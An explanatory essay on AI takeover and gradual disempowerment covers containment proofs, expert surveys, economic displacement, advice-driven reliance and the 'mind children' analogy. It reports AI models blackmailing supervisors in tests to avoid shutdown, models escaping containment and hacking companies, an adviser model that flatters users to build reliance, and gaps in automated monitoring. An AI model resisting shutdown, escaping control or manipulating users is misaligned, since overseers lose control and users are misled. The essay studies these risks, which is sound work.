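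### Physical limits and missing information

Thinking is only one part of most projects. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four to design it and six to see how patients respond. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. Go programs improved so fast partly because they did not have to wait for results. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero as having surpassed every human player within three days. In that time it played nearly five million games against itself and learned immediately who had won each one.

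Some information is also out of reach, however clever the forecaster. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If errors double every two days, a machine with measurements a thousand times more precise can forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings make an error about a thousand times larger. Elections and wars may be harder still to predict, because people change their behaviour in response to predictions.

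In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, applied this objection to a scenario in which an AI system exterminates people with an engineered virus. He compared making such a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. The temperature and the order of the steps have to be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing fail. Otherwise, he added, drug design would be very easy. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied that a machine would not need hands, because it could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. But that person would still have to repeat failed experiments until something worked, which Larsen's reply does not address.

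Physical limits make a sudden takeover harder, but they protect people much less over the long run, because power is relative and people face the same limits. A casino can't predict a roulette spin any better than its customers can, but a small advantage on every spin makes it richer than they are. A machine that planned somewhat better than its human competitors, thousands of times a day, could gain power over them in the same way. But people might have years to notice and respond, which they would not have if the machine could invent decisive weapons over a weekend.

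In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year. His guess is that there is a 25% chance the gap will be under two years, a 50% chance it will be under ten and a 75% chance it will be under fifty. He defines the second AI by what it could do if somebody gave it independent control of laboratories and factories, so his forecast doesn't cover how it would get that power.

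Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the predictions are too vague to test. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that they don't resemble religious arguments. People who expect machines to take over often answer that you can know a chess grandmaster will beat you without knowing the moves in advance. But that confidence rests on the grandmaster's record in thousands of games under fixed rules. Nobody has such a record for superintelligent machines, so the comparison explains why the prediction is vague but gives little reason to believe it.

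### Whether machines would want power

TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He worries more that a few organisations will control AI and, through it, what everyone reads. He gave his main reason in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because their ancestors competed for survival and status in social groups, and machines have no such ancestry.

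LeCun is right that intelligence does not by itself produce ambition. Many very intelligent people have no wish to run anything. But Russell's coffee robot doesn't need ambition to disable its off switch. It does so because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. To answer Russell, LeCun has to show that engineers can give machines goals that don't make power useful, or build in reliable limits on how machines pursue their goals. He believes they can, but the evolutionary history of human ambition does little to support this claim about engineering.

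A little experimental evidence comes from simulations, mentioned in TVW, in which AI models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed the simulations to see whether this would happen, so the results don't show how often it would happen elsewhere. The models had also learned from human writing, which has many characters who fight for their lives, and may have been imitating them rather than reasoning as Russell's robot does. Either explanation counts against the idea that a machine will accept shutdown merely because it did not evolve.

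### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, attack premise 3 more directly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that humans have gained it mostly through tools and knowledge. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but can alter the climate. If better tools rather than better brains explain the difference, people can use AI as another tool and become more powerful along with it.

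Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should concentrate on preventing machines from gaining power, which does not require solving alignment first. Engineers already have many ways to limit what other software can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system when its behaviour goes outside set limits, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend audits, continuous monitoring and, where possible, mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended.

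They also expect people to hand over important decisions to machines slowly. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these used simple statistical methods that were decades old, even though newer ones existed. Hospitals, courts and insurers are cautious because mistakes have serious consequences and someone is held responsible for them.

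*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes several of these claims: that advanced AI would spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that controlling machines without aligning them would be enough. Vinge's argument about competition also gives a reason to doubt that people would withhold power from AI, since a firm that lets AI agents sign contracts may beat one whose managers read every contract first. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit focused on AI's risks to society, says people are "handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy.

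Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence without access to anything is harmless, and their essay identifies the step that Bostrom's comparison leaves out. But their comparison with other tools is weak because other tools don't try to get around their restrictions, as a superintelligent machine might. Least privilege works against a program that stays within its permissions, or against an intruder about as clever as the people who set them. It is less clear that it would work against a machine that understood the computers better than its guards did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the guards would have AI too, but then people's safety would depend on whether they could trust the guards' AI, so alignment would still matter.

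In 2026, according to TVW, AI models under test ignored their instructions and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked into real companies. These incidents show that containment at leading companies can fail against machines well short of superintelligence, which weakens the case for relying on it alone. They also support Russell's point, since SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the agents in one attack were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. They do not show that machines could keep power once people noticed and tried to take it back, which premise 3 requires. They also do not settle whether better containment would have worked. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that AI companies are causing harm as a side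 effect of reckless experiments, and that common-sense safety rules would prevent it.

### Proofs that nobody can control a superintelligence

Some computer scientists claim to have settled the question of control mathematically. The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). It builds on a result about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Turing published a proof that no program can solve this problem for every possible program.

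The proof starts by supposing that there is a perfect harm checker, a program that reads any program and correctly determines whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program *T*, we can write a new program that runs *T* and then harms people. The new program harms people if and only if *T* finishes, so the checker's result would reveal whether *T* finishes. This works for every *T*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

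The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program, which doesn't rule out getting the right answer for a particular one. Anyone can see that a program that only adds two numbers will stop. Engineers have also proved mathematically that certain complete programs, including the core of an operating system, do what their specifications require.

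People could also use a cautious checker, which approves a program only when it can prove that the program is safe. It would reject some safe programs, but it would never approve a dangerous one. The halting problem doesn't rule out such a checker. A bank does something similar when it refuses a loan to an applicant whose income it can't verify, even though the applicant might well have repaid it.

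The proof also has very little to do with intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can detect every harmful program among spreadsheets and video games, yet people routinely use those safely. Superintelligence is different because of a practical problem that the proof does not address. Nobody knows how to define "harm" precisely enough for a mathematical proof, and nobody can currently prove much about what a very large neural network will do in the world.

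Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader case in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He collects impossibility results from several fields and adds a paradox of his own. A machine given the order "Disobey!" cannot obey without disobeying, so no machine can obey every order. This is true, but soldiers can't obey that order either, and generals still control armies. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably reaching attainable goals, which doesn't require obeying contradictory orders. Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and that those who want to build one should have to show it.

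### What researchers estimate

No argument settles the matter, so many people look to surveys of experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest series. It surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the survey in detail. AI Impacts wrote to researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

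The main question was how likely AI is to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

The question combines extinction with a permanent loss of human power, and people often leave one of them out when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But a respondent could also have answered 10% with a future in mind where everyone lives comfortably under machines that never give power back, so the survey cannot show how much of the 10% refers to extinction.

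Wording matters in other ways too. In the 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), some researchers gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question that covered every cause. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of these numbers are not careful estimates. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts nevertheless regards the answers to the different versions of the question as similar, and 5% and 10% may not be very far apart on such a vague subject.

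Other surveys asked different groups about different events. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a Nordic survey that explicitly included loss of control over the future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

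| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,489 published AI researchers (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Mean 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Cybernews: 103 AI researchers (Alliancy) | An AI catastrophe this century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet: 50 Nordic researchers and experts (Omni) | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050 | No agreement; three mathematicians gave 60–80% |
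| Audience at a Harvard event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Nearly the AI Impacts question, before the event began | Mean 50.5% |
| 272 AI experts (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its pessimism. The AI Impacts sample, if anything, underrepresents pessimists, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less and so received fewer invitations. Some of them are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, though Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he considers the risk from today's models low. Hinton called 10%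 within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Hinton's second remark applies to all these numbers. People who train neural networks know a lot about premise 2, but premises 3 and 4 are about politics, economics and war, in which most of them have no special training. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers commonly worry about losing control, but weak evidence of how likely that is to happen.

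When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers mostly worry about other things. Even in the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

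## How people could lose influence without any takeover

People could give power to machines one decision at a time, without anyone intending the overall result. A supermarket chain might let software choose its suppliers because it gets better prices, a ministry might let software draft its regulations because it finishes them the same afternoon, and a widower might talk to a chatbot in the evenings because it is patient and always available. They all have good reasons, and none of them is deciding whether humans should run the world. People could notice a machine trying to seize power and fight back, but Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary decisions like these could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever plotted against anyone.

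### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think people influence their institutions more by being needed than by deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee every morning because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns a wage too. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. An economy like this has to produce roughly what people want, because people do most of the work and most of the buying.

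Even harsh governments had a reason to build schools, since they wanted skilled workers and willing recruits. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Ideas also depend on people, so a cult that kills its members dies out with them, which sets a rough limit on how harmful a successful idea can be.

AI could remove the need for people in all of these roles. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. A machine that could do nearly all thinking would leave few other tasks for them to move to. Firms would then pay the owners of machines instead of workers, governments would tax data centres, and AI systems could write and spread ideas that no person believed. Institutions might still serve people out of habit or because the law required it, but they would no longer depend on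 them.

Anyone who kept people in charge of decisions would lose ground to competitors who handed them to AI. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while the other hands its decisions to AI and grows by 10%. After 30 years the first firm is 2.4 times its original size and the second is 17.4 times, so the first firm's share of their combined business has fallen from 50% to 12%. These growth rates are invented, but any lasting gap would shrink the slower firm's share. Countries face similar pressure in defence. Students may also stop training for a job years before machines can do it, because they expect the job to disappear.

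When people lose influence over one institution, they can lose it over others too. An industry that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Remedies can also reduce people's influence. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food. But they now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes, so they have less power over it.

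Institutions serve people only partly because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work and almost never serve as soldiers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after it struck oil in 1969. So votes and laws can protect people whom the state could do without. However, Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, army and oil rigs. Pensioners also have children and grandchildren whom the state needs. We don't know how well votes would protect people if the state needed almost nobody, because no country has been in that position.

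### Rulers who need no soldiers

Dean Ball, whose Strategic Futures team at OpenAI studies how free societies should adapt to AI, made a related argument about governments in September 2026, presenting it as his own view and not the company's. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume, who observed that rulers have only opinion to support them. He argues that if autonomous weapons replace soldiers, software replaces officials and data centres replace taxpayers, rulers may no longer need anyone's agreement. Ball adds that people could be heading toward disempowerment even while they still vote.

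Hume also noted that a ruler may need the support of only a few people. He wrote that a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. Guards sometimes refuse orders. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the parliament building. Replacing guards with machines that obeyed every order would remove this last check, which is a reason to worry about AI systems perfectly aligned with the person giving the orders.

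In Ball's scenario a few people might still rule, so humanity as a whole would keep some influence even though most people had none. Kulveit and colleagues think the rulers could lose their influence too. A president might ask an AI system what the law is, have it draft a new law, and rely on it to report whether the new law worked. She would still sign the bill but would have contributed very little to it.

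### Whether trade would keep people employed

Economists usually respond to the fear that people will have nothing left to sell by citing comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still employ him, because typing would take time she could spend operating.

Suppose a machine and a person can each write reports or pack boxes:

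| | Reports per hour | Boxes per hour | Reports given up to pack one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better at both writing reports and packing boxes, but the person gives up fewer reports to pack a box. If an hour of machine time costs $2, a report costs 2 cents and a box packed by machine costs 10 cents. The machine's owner can pay a person 8 cents to pack a box and save 2 cents. The person packs one box an hour, so he earns 8 cents an hour instead of the 2 cents he would earn writing reports. Both gain, as comparative advantage implies. But he earns only 80 cents in a ten-hour day, which buys very little food.

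Food would not become as cheap as reports, because growing it takes land, which machines need too. Crops store roughly 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels turn about 20% of it into electricity. Suppose the plot that would feed and house this man could earn $5 a day if covered with solar panels. He would then have to pay at least $5 a day to use it, more than six times his wage. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as one way people could struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

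The economists' reply works better if machine time stays scarce. If an hour of machine time cost $200, packing a box by machine would cost $10, and the man could earn nearly $10 an hour. Shortages of chips and electricity might keep machine time expensive for years. But as long as machine time sells for far more than it costs to provide, companies have a reason to build more machines, and the price will tend to fall.

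Horses show that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do some work, but it was no longer worth the price of their feed. Unlike horses, people can own land and shares, and can vote to give themselves an income. These are much better protections than comparative advantage, though they depend on people keeping their property rights and political power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities, and concludes that much of managing this risk would be making sure people's needs are still met.

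Wages might also be misleading. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, they rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. While machines do most of a job, the few steps that still need a person are the bottleneck, so people who can do those steps earn more. Once machines can do nearly all of those steps too, many people compete for the few that remain. Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people were still the bottleneck, the high wages could last.

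### Ants and servants

People who expect machines to have no use for us often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who founded AI Impacts, replied that ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes or chasing insects off crops. She estimated that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, more cheaply than a human sweeper. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what to do or promise them payment. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not stop them from trading with us.

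Grace is right that the usual comparison gets the reason wrong, but she concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us, since ants can do things that we cannot. People may also cost more to keep than their work is worth, whereas ants would be cheap to hire because a million of them can live on $3 a day. Grace notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, as ants could leave a house in return for a plate of honey. But the householder would pay only if the honey cost less than removing the ants.

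In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep us. People already work long hours to build its data centres, make its chips and mine its rare earths, and Stock thinks we are cheap labour. He also thinks machines would rather be in space, so they would have little reason to fight us for Earth.

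Stock then describes how a superintelligence could get rid of people if it tired of them. It would serve them well for a century, until robots ran the factories and nobody remembered how to farm, and then switch itself off. He estimates that 95% of people would die within months. Afterwards the machines would restart and hunt down the survivors. Stock does not expect this, but his story undermines his reassurance. Machines need people now because robots cannot yet do all the work. Samuel Butler also relied on this need in 1863 when he predicted that machines would treat people kindly. By the end of the century in Stock's story, robots can do all the work, so people are no longer useful, and they can no longer survive without the machines.

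### How an adviser gains influence

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the freedom to ignore an AI system's advice can lose its value over a long relationship. That freedom makes a system that can only give advice seem safe. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he cannot work out the route alone. He still wants to go to the same places, and no single set of directions harmed him.

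In the model, *ε* is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after every message:

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If each message has an *η* of 0.01 and reliance never fades, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 63% of the time after 100 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

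Oberman then supposes that the adviser's designers reward it for the user's approval. A flattering message is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it lowers approval by 0.1 units in the current round. But it also increases the user's reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, because reliant users question answers less and rate them higher. The adviser gives each round 95% of the weight of the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, a flattering first message gains about 0.097 weighted units in later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 it loses. With 16 rounds it gains about 0.102, so flattery increases the adviser's total reward. If the conversation never ends, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows the advice about 47% of the time. With a weight of 99% instead of 95%, the adviser continues until the user follows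 the advice about 90% of the time.

This result matters for safety testing because the same adviser with the same rewards behaves differently in short and long relationships. A pre-launch check that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the user's current reliance would not help, because every message passes while reliance grows. A fixed cap on reliance would limit how much people can lose by following bad advice. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

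The model leaves out some of the ways people respond to advice. A driver told to turn left might guess there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, but in the model he either obeys or does what he would have done anyway. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills through disuse, which would probably make things worse. The exact timing of the switch, at 16 rounds, depends on numbers Oberman chose for illustration. The most important assumption is that reliant users give more approval, and researchers can test it.

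### What happens in real conversations

Some evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered by that loss.

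One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a four-point scale from "none" to "severe", its ratings were within one point of human ratings over 95% of the time. The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what the user did next.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
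|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against his or her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

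In the worst cases, some users came to believe that intelligence agencies were stalking them and ended relationships because of it. Others sent partners messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and told Claude that the words did not feel like their own. These cases were rare, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The true rate of harm could be higher than the table shows, since people who regret following advice may never return to mention it. But the 8% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because "moderate" covers fairly ordinary behaviour, such as regularly asking what to do.

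Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, though the researchers could not tell whether the AI or the users had changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption about approval but doesn't prove it, because people may just enjoy hearing that they are right. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave fewer thumbs-ups than average, so approval falls when people notice the harm.

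Companies train their chatbots with preference models, which predict which answers people will like. The researchers tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's decisions. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how often Claude did this, which suggests that training with this preference model would not have much effect on users' dependence.

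### How much AI research people delegate

AI companies are also delegating the work of building AI to AI itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leads" is AL4, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at least AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

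Anthropic used Claude to produce these figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model might overrate its own contribution, and the company has commercial reasons to welcome a high figure. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key measurements. Until they do, the rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

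People at Anthropic can delegate work without necessarily losing influence, since they still choose what to build and can stop the work. Their supervision of it is more worrying. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further review. Most of that review was also automated, and about 50 transcripts a week reached people, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Because software selected those transcripts, the reviewers might never find out if it consistently missed some kind of misbehaviour.

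### Whether people could take the decisions back

In principle, voters and owners could reverse all of this whenever they liked, and people have reversed such decisions before. The Netherlands voted almost entirely by machine until campaigners showed in 2006 that they could tamper with the machines. Within a few years, the Dutch had returned to paper ballots and red pencils. Governments can also prevent delegation in the first place. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey, but the law still requires two pilots in the cockpit. Airlines don't lose customers by obeying, because their competitors have to employ two pilots as well.

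AI companies can still interrupt their own work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. But President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, and without common rules a company that slows down risks falling behind. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide that lets everyone verify that the others are complying.

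Property may give owners less control than they expect. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A shareholder can dismiss an AI manager, but only if she can tell that it is managing badly and has a replacement. Many voters might not want to reverse this loss of control, because doing so could hurt people whose pensions depend on AI companies or whose closest companion is a chatbot.

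Reversing course also gets harder the longer people wait. The Dutch could return to paper ballots because they still had polling stations and enough people who could count votes by hand. A country that had let machines provide all its medical care for thirty years could vote to bring back human doctors, but it would have nobody left to teach them.

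## If superintelligences treated humans as their parents

A society that could no longer take its decisions back from machines would depend on how the machines chose to treat it. One old hope is that they would look after people out of gratitude and affection, as grown children look after ageing parents.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the comparison famous in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that machines still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", but would become as complex as people within a century and eventually go beyond everything people know. He expected them to displace the human race, and this did not upset him. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) explained that he called them children because they would grow from people, learn human skills and share human goals and values. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) took up the phrase in *Will Robots Inherit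 the Earth?*, answering the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Like Unto Children*, expects the machines to feel compassion for people, as people do for elders near the end of their lives.

As a reason for hope, the comparison has four steps:

1. People make the machines out of human knowledge and culture, so the machines take on human values.
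2. Human values include caring for the parents who raised you.
3. The machines will regard humanity as the parent that raised them.
4. They will go on caring when they no longer need people for anything.

Minsky expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and brains until they became machines themselves, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He did not promise that machines would look after anyone. In his version the children carry on the family, which doesn't help parents who want to stay alive as they are. The idea still has followers. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests that they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

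Moravec promised people a "long, comfortable retirement", but he relied on law rather than affection to secure it. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected robots to take over industry until the owners held so much of the money that hardly anyone else could buy what the robots made. The majority would then vote to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age until it approached birth. Robots would never get the vote. Engineers would build corporate law into the machines' characters so that they would not want to cheat, and law-abiding companies would join forces against any that did. Moravec called this "disenfranchised bondage" and thought a robot could be built to enjoy it. He admitted that the machines would sometimes interpret their laws creatively, so people would have to keep adjusting the laws. This requires people who still understand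 what the machines are doing.

Moravec's safeguards are also hard to reconcile with calling machines "children". MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that if robots had minds like ours, our moral relation to them would be more like that of parents to children than that of strangers. Parents have no right to keep their grown children in bondage, so anyone who hopes machines will love us as their parents may have to give up the controls that Moravec thought would keep people safe.

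### Why children look after their parents

Grown children care for their parents because of attachment, because they remember depending on them, and because other people expect it. Training might give a machine some of these motives.

Evolution explains attachment to children much better than attachment to elderly parents. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how many extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is how many the helper gives up. For a parent and child, *r* is 0.5. Suppose *c* is also 0.5. Saving an infant who will grow up to have two children gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is greater than *c*. Helping a mother who is past childbearing gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, unless she helps to raise her grandchildren. Minsky suggested that help with grandchildren might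 explain why humans live so long, but he also noted that evolution may favour offspring who don't have to compete with living parents.

Machines share no genes with us, but training can take the place of natural selection by reinforcing whatever behaviour earns a reward. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) proposed a robot that would model the feelings of the people around it and register trouble whenever the model showed distress. It would then learn to avoid whatever had led to the distress, and so to act kindly. But a robot that loses a point for every distressed person it notices does equally well by comforting them, drugging them or staying away from them. Moravec also wanted the robot's reasoning to be able to override its instincts in exceptional circumstances, which means it could override its kindness too.

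A trained machine might act attached without feeling anything. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that it is unethical to replace real company with robots in the care of old people, because robots only simulate company. The lack of real feeling matters a great deal to a lonely widow, but less to a population mainly worried about whether the machines will leave it enough land to grow food.

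A child's dependence is harder to reproduce in machines. A child spends nearly two decades relying on people who could have neglected her, and she remembers it. Machines rely on people for electricity and repairs, but most of the people whose writing a language model learned from didn't know they were helping to raise it, and the companies that did know wanted to sell it. The machines' dependence will also end if robots take over the repairs. The machines would then need patience with people. Minsky thought mind-children could think a million times faster than people, and at that speed a parent's five-minute phone call would feel like nine and a half years.

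Norms are the easiest of the three to teach, because human writing is full of them. A language model can already explain filial duty well. But people who know the duty often ignore it, so Singapore passed a law in 1995 that lets parents over 60 who cannot support themselves claim maintenance from their children. Since 2013, China has required grown children to visit or keep in touch with their elderly parents. To the extent that these laws work, they do so because judges can penalise neglectful children and neighbours can shame them. Nobody could do that to a superintelligence, so it would have to care about the norm itself.

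The writing also contains much that no parent would want a child to copy. HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports that Geoffrey Hinton wants people to shape a machine's goodness from the beginning, and that he asked whether you would teach your child to read from the diaries of serial killers. The blogger James Wallace Harris (2015), in *Appeasing Our Future AI Descendants*, suggests that people should become better parents before they create AI descendants. Companies can and should choose what their models read, but removing the diaries takes away one bad influence without making a model devoted to anyone.

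### Hinton's mother and baby

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton reversed the comparison, making AI the mother and humans the baby. He argued that any clever AI agent will soon develop the goals of staying alive and gaining more control, so attempts to keep it submissive will fail. Harrison Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* reports him saying that the only known model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He thought nothing else would end well for people: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes his proposal as no longer trying to dominate AI and instead taking the role of the baby.

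A baby can get its mother to act without being strong, because its crying triggers an instinct she already has. If the machine is the mother rather than the child, less is required of it, since it doesn't have to remember a childhood or feel grateful. Hamilton's rule also favours care from parent to child over the reverse. Moravec had already cited "self-sacrificing mothers of all species" in 1994 as evidence that a mind can enjoy serving others.

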